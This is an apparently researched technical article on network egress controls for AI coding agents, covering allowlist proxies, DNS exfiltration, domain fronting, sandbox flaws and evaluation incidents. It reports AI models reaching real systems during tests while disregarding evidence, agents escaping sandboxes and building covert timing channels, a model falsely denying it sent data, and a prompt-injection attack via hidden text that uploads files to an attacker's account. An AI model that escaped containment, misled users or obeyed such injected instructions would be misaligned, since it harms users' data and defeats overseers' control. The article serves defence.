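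The test environments lacked an ordinary block on outgoing traffic, so the models didn't have to break out of anything, unlike OpenAI's models in July, which exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about it. An unnamed source gave a somewhat different account in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), saying that the sandboxes had internet access to make the results realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on how such tests should run. On either account, a single test connection before the first run would have exposed the problem.

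No one noticed the incidents for months. The earliest known one took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic began looking on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The first three incidents to come to light included runs from April, which Anthropic found on July 24. The two affected organisations it first managed to reach hadn't detected anything either. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor for outside connections would have had plenty of time to intervene.

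The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found those runs, which included the January incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

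That is reassuring about incidents on this scale, but less so about small leaks, because a transcript contains only what the model wrote and what its tools returned, and a program can contact a server without printing anything. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have examined the network logs more thoroughly.

Telling the models that they were offline may have made matters worse. Claude repeatedly treated real systems as part of the simulation. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was a complete replica. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It now recommends that prompts instruct the model ("You should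 not access the internet") instead of making a claim about the environment that may be false.

The same false belief can mislead monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a new set of these monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because they relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly classified the environment as simulated. A log of outgoing connections would have shown traffic to real addresses regardless of what the model believed.

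### The laboratories cut the connection

Anthropic's new default, published on August 31, 2026, is to run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets.

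Anthropic also conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside its evaluations, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

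On October 9, Anthropic went further and cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Constantin reported. On the same day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, including cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used link shorteners to get around limits on its fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. Giving the agent a cached copy of the website would have kept the form from reaching the agency. Better protection against escapes wouldn't have helped, because an agent needs only ordinary web access to submit a form.

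OpenAI's rule came after a second failure of its own. On September 20, an agent working on a training task involving search found a badly configured DNS server and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Name lookups had also provided a way out for the pre-approved commands in Claude Code. OpenAI's monitoring detected the traffic within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

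On October 23, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened its containment and now trains all its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says the rule will remain until better safeguards exist. The rule is part of a wider policy described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. At the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job and alerts the security team. Staff can also order a halt, which takes effect within 35 seconds even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop.

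The isolation is still incomplete. According to Constantin, tests need some outside connections so that staff can run and monitor them. OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several bugs to escape from small virtual machines, and others sent signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to the open-source projects behind several common sandboxes, and began monitoring for the hidden signals. It reported that the agents had found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

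The rule also stops applying when OpenAI's employees start using a new model for their own work, before its public release. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code. OpenAI requires alignment tests before this stage, then monitors everything the model does, especially for attempts to send confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

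## Allowing only listed domains through a proxy

Many coding tasks need some network access, for example to fetch a missing package or test against a live service. An egress proxy can provide it by running outside the sandbox and connecting only to destinations on an allowlist. In the Codex example, curl's request would go to the proxy, which would block it because the attacker's server isn't on the allowlist, and the commit would stay in the sandbox.

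A request for a permitted site goes through six steps:

1. The sandbox blocks every direct route to the network.
2. The program's connection goes to the proxy instead.
3. The proxy reads the name of the site that the program wants.
4. It compares the name with the allowlist and refuses the request if nothing matches.
5. It looks up the site's numeric address and checks that too.
6. It connects to that address and passes data in both directions.

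A proxy that looked up a domain name before checking it against the list would send out a DNS query that the agent had composed, even if it then refused the connection.

### Forcing traffic through the proxy

Many command-line programs, including curl and npm, use a proxy if environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY` give its address. But a program can ignore these variables, and an agent can unset them. If the sandbox still has a direct route out, the allowlist restricts only the programs that use the proxy.

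Claude Code's sandbox sets the variables and also removes the direct route. On Linux, according to Anthropic, commands run in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, the Seatbelt framework blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the variables therefore fails to connect.

GitHub's firewall for agents in automated jobs doesn't depend on the variables. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, rules in the Linux kernel redirect web traffic from the agent's container to Squid, a widely used open-source proxy. Rules on the host machine drop nearly all traffic that leaves by another route. Before the agent starts, the container drops its permission to change firewall rules. Any container the agent launches joins the same network, and the host's rules apply to it too.

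The host's rules also block the agent's traffic if part of the firewall fails. If Squid crashes, connections time out. If the redirection rules never take effect, the agent's traffic tries to go directly to the internet and the host drops it. Someone with administrator rights on the host could delete the rules, but GitHub accepts this risk because anyone with those rights could already read the job's secrets.

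### Finding out which site the program wants

To reach an encrypted site through a proxy, a program normally sends a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a tunnel to a given host and port. The SOCKS proxy protocol works similarly for any TCP connection, the type used by most web, SSH and database traffic. If a firewall redirects the connection to the proxy without the program's involvement, the proxy can instead read the server's name from the first TLS message, which usually contains it unencrypted. With plain HTTP, the proxy can read the whole request, including the Host header that identifies the site.

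| Source of the name | What it gives the proxy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS query | The name that a program looks up | Connections to a numeric address, which need no lookup |
| CONNECT or SOCKS request | The host and port that the program asks for | Everything inside the encrypted connection |
| TLS server name | The name in the program's first TLS message | Everything inside the connection, and the true destination if the proxy doesn't look up the name itself |
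| Host header, after decryption | The site named in the request | The owner of the account that receives the data |

A program could open a connection to an attacker's IP address and put a listed name in the TLS message. The attacker would receive the data if the proxy forwarded the connection to that address. The proxy could prevent this by looking up the listed name itself and connecting to the result, which would send the data to the real site.

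A program can also reach an unlisted site through domain fronting, which uses one name outside an encrypted connection and another inside it. Content delivery networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can ask the proxy for a listed site on such a network, then name an unlisted site in the encrypted Host header. The request reaches the unlisted site if the network directs requests by the Host header and doesn't check that the two names match. Anthropic warns that domain fronting may work against Claude Code's proxy, which doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An earlier version of Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes called the problem "inherent to HTTPS proxying", but that is true only if the proxy leaves the traffic encrypted. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the Host header with the name in the CONNECT request.

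### Decrypting the traffic

TLS is designed to stop anyone from impersonating a site, so a proxy needs help from the operator to read encrypted requests. In TLS interception, the operator creates a private certificate authority and makes the sandbox trust it. For each connection, the proxy uses that authority to issue a certificate for the requested site. It decrypts and checks the request, then sends it on over a second encrypted connection to the real server.

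GitHub's Squid firewall can optionally intercept encrypted traffic. It creates a new certificate authority for each session, limits its certificate to one day, and deletes the key afterwards. Only the agent's container trusts the certificate. With interception on, a rule can cover part of a site. An example in GitHub's *Network Permissions* allows one organisation's pages on github.com instead of the whole domain.

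Rules about HTTP methods also depend on interception, because the method, such as GET or POST, is inside the encrypted request. The proxy in the local version of Codex has a "limited" mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. According to its documentation, *network proxy*, this mode refuses encrypted connections unless interception is on, and it refuses all SOCKS traffic. If it let through requests it couldn't check, the limit would apply to almost no requests, since most sites use encryption.

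Interception breaks programs that use certificate pinning, which accept only particular certificates for their server. It also gives the proxy access to every password and document that passes through, and anyone who stole the authority's key could impersonate sites to the sandbox. GitHub considered building its firewall on mitmproxy, which is designed for interception and might have caught secrets in the body of a POST request. It chose Squid instead because programs in the sandbox needed no changes and their traffic stayed encrypted all the way to the destination.

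### Wildcards and numeric addresses

The same entry can match different hosts in different products. In the local version of Codex, `example.com` matches only that exact host, `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the firewall for GitHub Copilot's coding agent, a plain `example.com` covers all its subdomains. An administrator who copied a list from Codex to Copilot could therefore permit many more hosts without noticing.

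In Claude Code, a rule that lets the web-fetching tool visit a domain also lets shell commands connect to it. Choosing "don't ask again" at a network prompt saves the same type of rule. A user who only wanted the agent to read a site's documentation may therefore also allow the agent's scripts to upload data to that site.

A listed name can lead to an unsafe address, because whoever runs the domain's name server chooses the address. It might point to the user's own machine, or be 169.254.169.254, where cloud providers offer credentials to virtual machines. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that resolve only to local addresses like these. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The proxy still allows listed names that lead to addresses on a company's private network, such as those beginning with 10. Codex blocks those too unless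 the user makes an exception.

If the proxy looks up a name once to check the address and again to connect, an attacker can try to get around the check by having their name server return a public address the first time and a private one the second. OpenAI acknowledges that Codex's check reduces the risk of this attack, called DNS rebinding, but doesn't eliminate it. A complete fix would make the proxy connect to the exact address that passed the check. The attacker needs control of a name that the list permits, so the risk is greatest when the list includes broad wildcards.

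If a program tries to connect to an IP address instead of a domain name, no domain entry matches, so a strict proxy refuses the request unless the list contains that address.

### Programs that can't use the proxy

Behind a proxy built for web traffic, other programs can't reach even the hosts on the list. In Claude Code's sandbox, plain SSH connections and most database drivers fail because they ignore the proxy variables. Anything that doesn't run over TCP also fails, including `ping` and HTTP/3. GitHub's Squid firewall drops SSH and other non-web protocols. Docker's sandboxes, by contrast, send every outgoing TCP connection through the proxy, so a rule can permit SSH to a particular host.

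Anthropic suggests running tools that can't use the proxy outside the sandbox, where the domain list doesn't apply. For example, if a user exempts `git push` because it uses SSH, the agent can push the project to any server.

Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode it asks the user first, unless an existing rule already allows the command. So if a user has allowed all curl commands to avoid repeated prompts, a curl request blocked by the domain list can be retried outside the sandbox, where the list doesn't apply, without another prompt. Users can turn off these retries with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting.

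Other parts of the agent never use the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in web-fetching tool has its own permission rules. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give agents extra tools, run with the user's full access. Copilot's firewall covers only what the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. An attacker could instruct the agent to send data with one of these uncovered tools instead of curl.

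The remedy is to put the entire agent and its helpers inside one boundary. GitHub's Squid firewall does this for MCP servers that the agent launches, and Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandbox software.

### Data in a name lookup

A sandbox that refuses every connection can still leak data through DNS. A domain name consists of labels separated by dots, and each label can hold up to 63 characters. Base32, an encoding that uses only 32 characters, stores five bits in each, so a 240-bit access token takes 48 characters and fits in one label. If the agent looks up a name made of that label and a domain the attacker owns, a single query can deliver the whole token.

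The agent can send that query to its usual resolver, the server that looks up names for it, and the resolver will pass the query on to the attacker's name server. GitHub overlooked this route when it described its Squid firewall. The firewall let the agent send DNS queries only to trusted resolvers, by default Google's, and GitHub expected this to prevent leaks to an attacker's DNS server. The restriction does block queries sent directly to the attacker's server, but Google's resolver would pass on a query for any name under the attacker's domain.

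BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, demonstrated such a leak in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents. Amazon had advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as complete isolation. From inside the sandbox, the researchers tried to contact a domain they controlled. The connection failed, but their name server received the DNS query.

They then built a two-way channel. Code in the sandbox put its output into the names it looked up, and the researchers' server hid commands in the numeric addresses it returned, using three of the four numbers in each address to encode characters. Through this channel, the researchers read customer records and keys from a test storage account that the sandbox had permission to use. Each query carried up to 60 characters of base64, or 45 bytes, so a one-megabyte file would have taken more than 22,000 queries. A password or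 an access key needs only one or two, too few to trigger a limit on volume.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on September 1, 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It explained that the sandbox needed name lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and Amazon closed the channel in April.

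ChatGPT's environment for running Python had the same weakness. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) demonstrates this with a custom version of ChatGPT posing as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results, the patient's name and the model's medical assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. Check Point Research says the user saw no warning because the model assumed the environment couldn't send anything out. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

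The remedy is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver. A program passes the domain name to the proxy in its CONNECT or SOCKS request, and the proxy looks it up only after finding it on the list. Claude Code's sandbox works roughly this way on Linux, where a program that tries its own lookup gets an error because it has no route to a DNS server.

Wildcard entries can let an agent send data out through DNS queries again. If the list permits every subdomain of a hosting company and customers can run name servers for their own subdomains, the proxy will forward queries to a customer's server. If an entry permits all domains, the proxy will look up any name the agent invents.

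### How the products compare

| | Codex, cloud | Codex, local | Copilot coding agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Network off | Network off | Firewall on | Sandbox off |
| Starting list | Empty, 71 preset domains, or all domains | Empty | GitHub's hosts and common package sources | Empty |
| Unlisted host | Blocked | Blocked or sent for approval | Blocked, with a warning | Depends on the mode |
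| Limits within a site | HTTP methods | HTTP methods | URL paths | Ports |

OpenAI's preset list for Codex's cloud version includes small, specialised domains such as rubygems.org and very large ones such as github.com, google.com and azure.com. The attacker's server in the Codex example is not on the list, so the preset would block the leak even without a limit on HTTP methods.

In the local version, turning on network access doesn't start the proxy, which is a separate feature. Commands can connect to anything if network access is on and the proxy is off, but they can't reach any external host if both are on and no domains are listed.

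Copilot's firewall comes with a recommended list that covers package sources for common operating systems and programming languages, container registries and certificate authorities. When it blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request (the agent's proposed code change) with the blocked address and the command that made the request. The developer can then judge whether the list is too short or the agent tried something suspicious. GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

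Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. In manual mode, a command that contacts a new domain waits for the user's decision. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and a classifier reviews them with the command. Approval opens those hosts only while that command runs, which avoids a permanent list that grows with every task. However, the restriction is then only as reliable as the classifier or, in manual mode, a user who may approve most prompts without much thought. The stricter `strictAllowlist` setting refuses every unlisted host without asking.

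### Two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic has fixed two errors in Claude Code's sandbox that let traffic past the user's list of allowed domains. In the earlier one, an empty list gave commands access to the entire internet, although the documentation said it would block all network access. In *allowedDomains*, Guan (2025) traced the problem to a single line of code that turned on network restrictions only if the list contained at least one domain.

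Aonan Guan, a security researcher, confirmed the flaw in Claude Code on Linux and reported it on November 21, 2025. A developer with the username bendrucker had raised it on GitHub three days earlier, and the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits the GitHub report. The faulty code was in sandbox-runtime, a separate library that Claude Code uses. Anthropic fixed the library in version 0.0.16 on November 24 and Claude Code in version 2.0.55 on November 26. The new code turns on the restrictions whenever the user has configured the network, and uses the count only to decide whether to start the proxy.

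INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the flaw that leaked data through `ping`. Guan considers the score too low for a fault that removed the whole network boundary. Anthropic issued the advisory for the library but declined to issue one for Claude Code, saying the root cause was in the library. Claude Code's release note mentioned a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" but no security problem, so users had little reason to check whether data had leaked.

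The later flaw arose because the proxy's filter and the operating system read the same name differently. Suppose the user's list has a wildcard entry that permits all subdomains of google.com. A program in the sandbox could send the proxy a SOCKS request for an attacker's domain followed by a null byte (a character with the value zero) and ".google.com". The filter checked the end of the name and approved it. The operating system treated the null byte as the end of the name, so it looked up and connected to the attacker's domain. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) quotes published research in which Guan wrote that the flaw affected people who used wildcard entries.

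According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the flaw had been present since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. Anthropic says its own team found it, published the fix in the library's code on March 27, 2026, and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan reported the flaw on April 3, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version, so the two accounts disagree about whether 2.1.88 and 2.1.89 are safe. As of May 2026, Anthropic had not published a security advisory or mentioned the flaw in its release notes.

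Guan doesn't dispute Anthropic's dates and objects mainly to its silence. He told Lyons that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because the user wrongly believes there is a boundary. That goes too far as a general claim, since even the flawed filter stopped ordinary requests to unlisted sites. The argument is more convincing for people who let Claude Code run sandboxed commands without approval, because they had given up approval in the belief that the sandbox would protect them.

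### Failing closed

Both errors came from small pieces of custom code that allowed traffic in a case the programmers had not planned for. A safer design blocks the connection whenever the list is missing, the name contains characters that no hostname can have, or the lookup fails. It also converts the name to a standard form once and uses that form to match, look up and connect, so the filter and the operating system can't interpret the name differently.

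Claude Code doesn't yet follow this principle everywhere. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. To prevent Claude Code from starting in that case, an administrator has to turn on `failIfUnavailable`.

Companies that write their own proxy take on all of this work. Claude Code lets users replace its built-in proxy with one that inspects or logs traffic, but its domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses then stop applying to that traffic. SOCKS and web traffic use separate ports, so if the user redirects only one, a command can still connect through whichever proxy has the weaker rules. A company that already has a proxy on its network can avoid these problems by placing it after the built-in one. Claude Code then checks the domain list before passing the connection on, but leaves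 the check for local addresses to the company's proxy.

Attempting one connection with an empty allowlist would have exposed the flaw that Guan reported in November. That test would have missed the null-byte flaw, and a test with an ordinary unlisted domain probably would have too. To find the null-byte flaw, a tester would have had to send malformed names and record where the proxy connected.

### Choosing the list

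A practical way to choose the domains is to start with an empty list, run typical jobs on a trusted project, and see what the proxy refuses. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error". A single program can need several domains. Python's package installer looks up packages at pypi.org but downloads them from pythonhosted.org, so if only pypi.org is listed, it can find a package but not download it.

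The documentation for Codex, Copilot and Claude Code gives no figures for how much work an allowlist blocks. The problems it describes are failed installations, database tools that can't connect, and interruptions while someone approves a host. How often these happen will depend on the work. A project with fixed dependencies may need two or three package sites, while an agent researching an unfamiliar error may need a page from a site nobody could have predicted. A company could measure the effect on its own projects by running the same jobs with and without the allowlist and comparing how many succeed.

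A list that blocks too much can also weaken security, because users respond by adding wildcards or moving commands out of the sandbox. In Claude Code, developers can add domains to their organisation's list unless an administrator locks it. If the list is locked, someone has to answer requests for new domains quickly enough that developers don't look for another way around it.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) advises approving one exact host instead of a cloud provider's whole domain. For example, any customer of Microsoft's Azure can rent a machine with a name under azure.com, so a wildcard for that domain also allows an attacker's machine. Codex's preset includes azure.com, so it has the same weakness if its entries cover subdomains. They would have to cover subdomains for the debian.org entry to allow Debian's main download server.

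PromptArmor also recommends asking who controls the domain, and whether an attacker could have the agent submit data to the attacker's own account there. The second risk is high for package registries and code-hosting sites because anyone can open an account, but coding agents need these sites most.

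## Leaks through approved destinations

An allowlist limits which hosts an agent can contact, but many hosts let anyone with an account receive data through them. GitHub, Google and Amazon each serve many customers from shared domains, and a proxy that checks only the domain can't distinguish between those customers. If the script in the Codex example had posted the commit to the attacker's GitHub account instead of a private server, a proxy with GitHub on its allowlist would have let the request through.

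An attacker with an account on an approved service can give the agent a key to that account and have it upload data there. An agent can also use the victim's own account to publish data where anyone can read it. Some approved servers contact other machines on request, for example to fetch a web page, so an attacker can use them as relays.

PromptArmor gives examples of leaks through domains that companies often approve. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, so an agent that can reach npm to install packages may also be able to publish one containing private files. On GitHub, an agent can put data in a public repository (a project's store of files) or a gist (a page for sharing snippets). Google Docs shares a domain with Google Forms, where a link with pre-filled answers can carry data to an attacker's form.

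### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can open a folder that the user selects. When Anthropic released it as a preview in January 2026, the virtual machine blocked most domains but allowed api.anthropic.com, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API. The same domain hosts the Files API, which lets customers upload documents for Claude to use.

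Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use the Files API to steal documents. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, linked to the disclosure on January 14. The attack has five steps:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a Word document that poses as a skill for real-estate work. It contains hidden instructions in white, one-point type with the lines squeezed together.
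3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, and Claude reads the hidden text.
4. Following the instructions, Claude runs a curl command that uploads the largest available file to the Files API, using a key from the attacker's Anthropic account.
5. The proxy permits the request because it is going to api.anthropic.com, and Anthropic's server stores the file in the account that the key belongs to.

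In this attack, the attacker deliberately shared their own API key, rather than stealing someone else's, so that the stolen file would be sent to the attacker's account. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file, a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

Cowork never asked for approval. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, but the user could see the details of the request only by expanding a "Running command" block. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers.

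The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to upload customer records after a user supplied a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so its tests show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Anthropic had known about the weakness for almost three months. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated it in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Claude could run code there with a network setting called "Package managers only", whose list of allowed domains began with api.anthropic.com. In the demonstration, a malicious document led Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to the researcher's account. The API accepted files of up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could send several.

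Anthropic closed the researcher's report within an hour on October 25, saying it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Five days later, the company confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a process error. Embrace The Red had suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's own account, but data could still leak this way when Cowork launched.

### The repair

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began preparing an update to Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic later described the fix as a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects any request that uses a key supplied by a malicious file.

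The proxy also blocks headers that would enable server-side fetching, in which Anthropic's server retrieves a web address for the customer. Checking the token wouldn't prevent a leak through this feature, because an agent could use the correct token to request an address on the attacker's site that contains private data. Anthropic's server would then send the data to the attacker when it fetched the address.

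Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request with the attacker's key from a request sent by the attacker's own computer. Both contain a valid key and a file to upload, and neither shows whose folder the file came from. The virtual machine has only one session and one correct token, so a check there can identify any other key as wrong.

Code that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to disable a proxy running there. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine could make the same check if it had the token. The check has to happen before the request reaches the API, where it mixes with everyone else's traffic.

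### An allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities

After the leak, Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, as it had previously thought. An entry gives the agent every function it can reach through the domain. Listing api.anthropic.com had allowed Cowork to call the model and also to upload files to any Anthropic account. A domain entry can cover hundreds of operations on other people's accounts, so it is much broader than Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, which was a capability for one particular file.

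On this view, someone who approves a domain needs to know what the service can do as well as who runs it, and what it can do may change after the review. If the service adds an upload feature on that domain, every list that includes the domain will permit the feature without anyone editing the list.

Anthropic also draws a lesson about software quality, saying that the virtual machine and other standard components held up, while "our custom allowlist proxy was the piece that failed". That isn't quite right, because the proxy worked as designed and the mistake was in the rule it enforced. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same list of domains would have allowed the upload too.

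The model might have helped in some cases. Anthropic says there was nothing anomalous for its model-level defences to catch, but in the October tests Claude often refused the injected instructions, apparently because an API key in plain text looked suspicious. These refusals were unreliable, since the researcher got around them by mixing in harmless code.

### Secrets published from the victims' own accounts

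The Cowork repair works because the attacker's key differs from the session's token. In August 2025, an attack on users of Nx, a popular software build tool, leaked secrets through GitHub without using an attacker's account.

The attacker exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated GitHub jobs, stole the token for publishing Nx packages, and released malicious versions on npm on August 26. According to *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, a script in these packages ran during installation on Linux and macOS. It searched for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. The data was encoded in base64 two or three times, which anyone could reverse.

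GitHub disabled the repositories the next morning. They had been public for about eight hours, long enough for the attacker and others to copy them. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attack exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, and researchers verified over 2,000 distinct ones.

Wiz also considers why the attacker chose GitHub. The attacker had apparently stolen Nx's publishing token using webhook.site, a public service that records the requests it receives. But webhook.site limits anonymous users to 100 records, too few for an attack on this scale. With either service, the attacker didn't have to set up a server that investigators might trace. An attacker facing an allowlist has another reason to prefer GitHub, because a coding agent is much more likely to have permission to reach GitHub than webhook.site.

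If the malware found an AI agent (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q) on the victim's machine, it also prompted the agent to list files that might be sensitive. About half the victims had at least one of these tools. The method produced stolen files in fewer than a quarter of cases, partly because Claude refused nearly a quarter of the requests. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the roughly 20,000 files taken this way, so the parts of the script that didn't use AI caused most of the damage.

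In a second attack, someone used the stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, affecting at least 480 accounts. An egress proxy on a victim's network couldn't have stopped this, because the attacker sent the requests from elsewhere. More than a day after GitHub took down the first repositories, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub later revoked most of them.

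Many of the infected machines were developers' own computers, but the same script could run in an agent's sandbox whenever the agent installed a package. If the sandbox allowed access to GitHub's API and contained a GitHub token, neither a list of allowed domains nor a rule that accepted only the user's own account would have stopped the upload. A proxy would have had to distinguish reading code from creating a repository to block the upload.

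### Approved servers that contact a third party

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 13, 2026) describes a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. AIR, an AI security startup, found that code in the sandbox could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server send a request, with information from the sandbox, to a server that the attacker controlled.

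The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so Vercel's firewall handled only permitted traffic. Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to patch the flaw. No report of a fix had appeared by early December. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but couldn't rule it out.

Rules about accounts or web addresses may not help here, because the certificate is sent during connection setup, not in the request itself. For most permitted domains, Vercel's firewall reads the server's name and passes the encrypted connection through unchanged. A proxy that uses TLS interception makes its own connection to the server, so in principle a certificate from the sandbox would reach only the proxy.

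The operator of the approved server can also limit which machines that server may contact. This is practical for a company's own package mirror or internal tools. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a service, Artifactory, in July. A company can't do this for a public website, so it has to rely on the site's owner or leave the site off the approved list.

### Narrower rules

A proxy can narrow a domain entry by checking the account, the operation, the item that the operation affects, or the amount of data. The Cowork and Nx leaks are useful tests of these rules because both went through approved hosts:

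| Rule | What the proxy must see | What the service must do | Cowork upload | Nx upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only a known credential | Decrypted headers | Nothing extra | Blocked | Allowed, since the token was the victim's |
| Accept only the company's accounts | Decrypted headers, to add a label | Check the label against the account | Blocked | Allowed if the victim's account was on the list |
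| Read-only methods | Decrypted method | Avoid accepting data through GET | Blocked, along with calls to the model | Blocked |
| Listed paths | Decrypted URL | Give each operation its own address | Blocked | Blocked |
| Listed repositories | Decrypted URL, sometimes the body | Name the repository in the request | Not applicable | Blocked |
| Maximum upload size | Volume of traffic | Nothing extra | Depends on the file | Small secrets allowed |

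#### Accounts

Cowork's proxy needs to recognise only one token. A company with thousands of employees would struggle to keep a list of every valid key, so some services check accounts themselves. The company's proxy adds a header with the company's ID to each request, and the service refuses the request if the account doesn't belong to that company. Network administrators call this a tenant restriction, where a tenant is one customer organisation on a shared service.

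GitHub offers such a restriction to companies that manage their employees' accounts. It checks website logins, access tokens, and Git traffic over HTTPS, and returns an error if the account is from outside the company. An agent holding an attacker's token could not then use it to upload files to the attacker's account. One header can list up to 20 enterprises, according to GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025).

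Anthropic has a similar feature for its business customers. Its *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains that Anthropic checks the header against API keys as well as ordinary logins. If Cowork's traffic passed through a company proxy that added this header, Anthropic could refuse the attacker's key, because it would know which organisation's network the request came from. It couldn't know this without the header.

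The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header. Anthropic also instructs administrators to set the header on every request, replacing any existing value. If the proxy only filled in missing headers, code in the sandbox could add a header with the attacker's organisation ID first, and the proxy would leave it there.

GitHub's restriction doesn't cover SSH, so a company has to block SSH connections to GitHub separately. It also has to block Codespaces, GitHub's online coding environment. The restriction can interfere with legitimate work, such as contributing to an open-source project from a personal account. GitHub suggests a separate network without the header for people who need this, but an agent on that network could again upload to any account.

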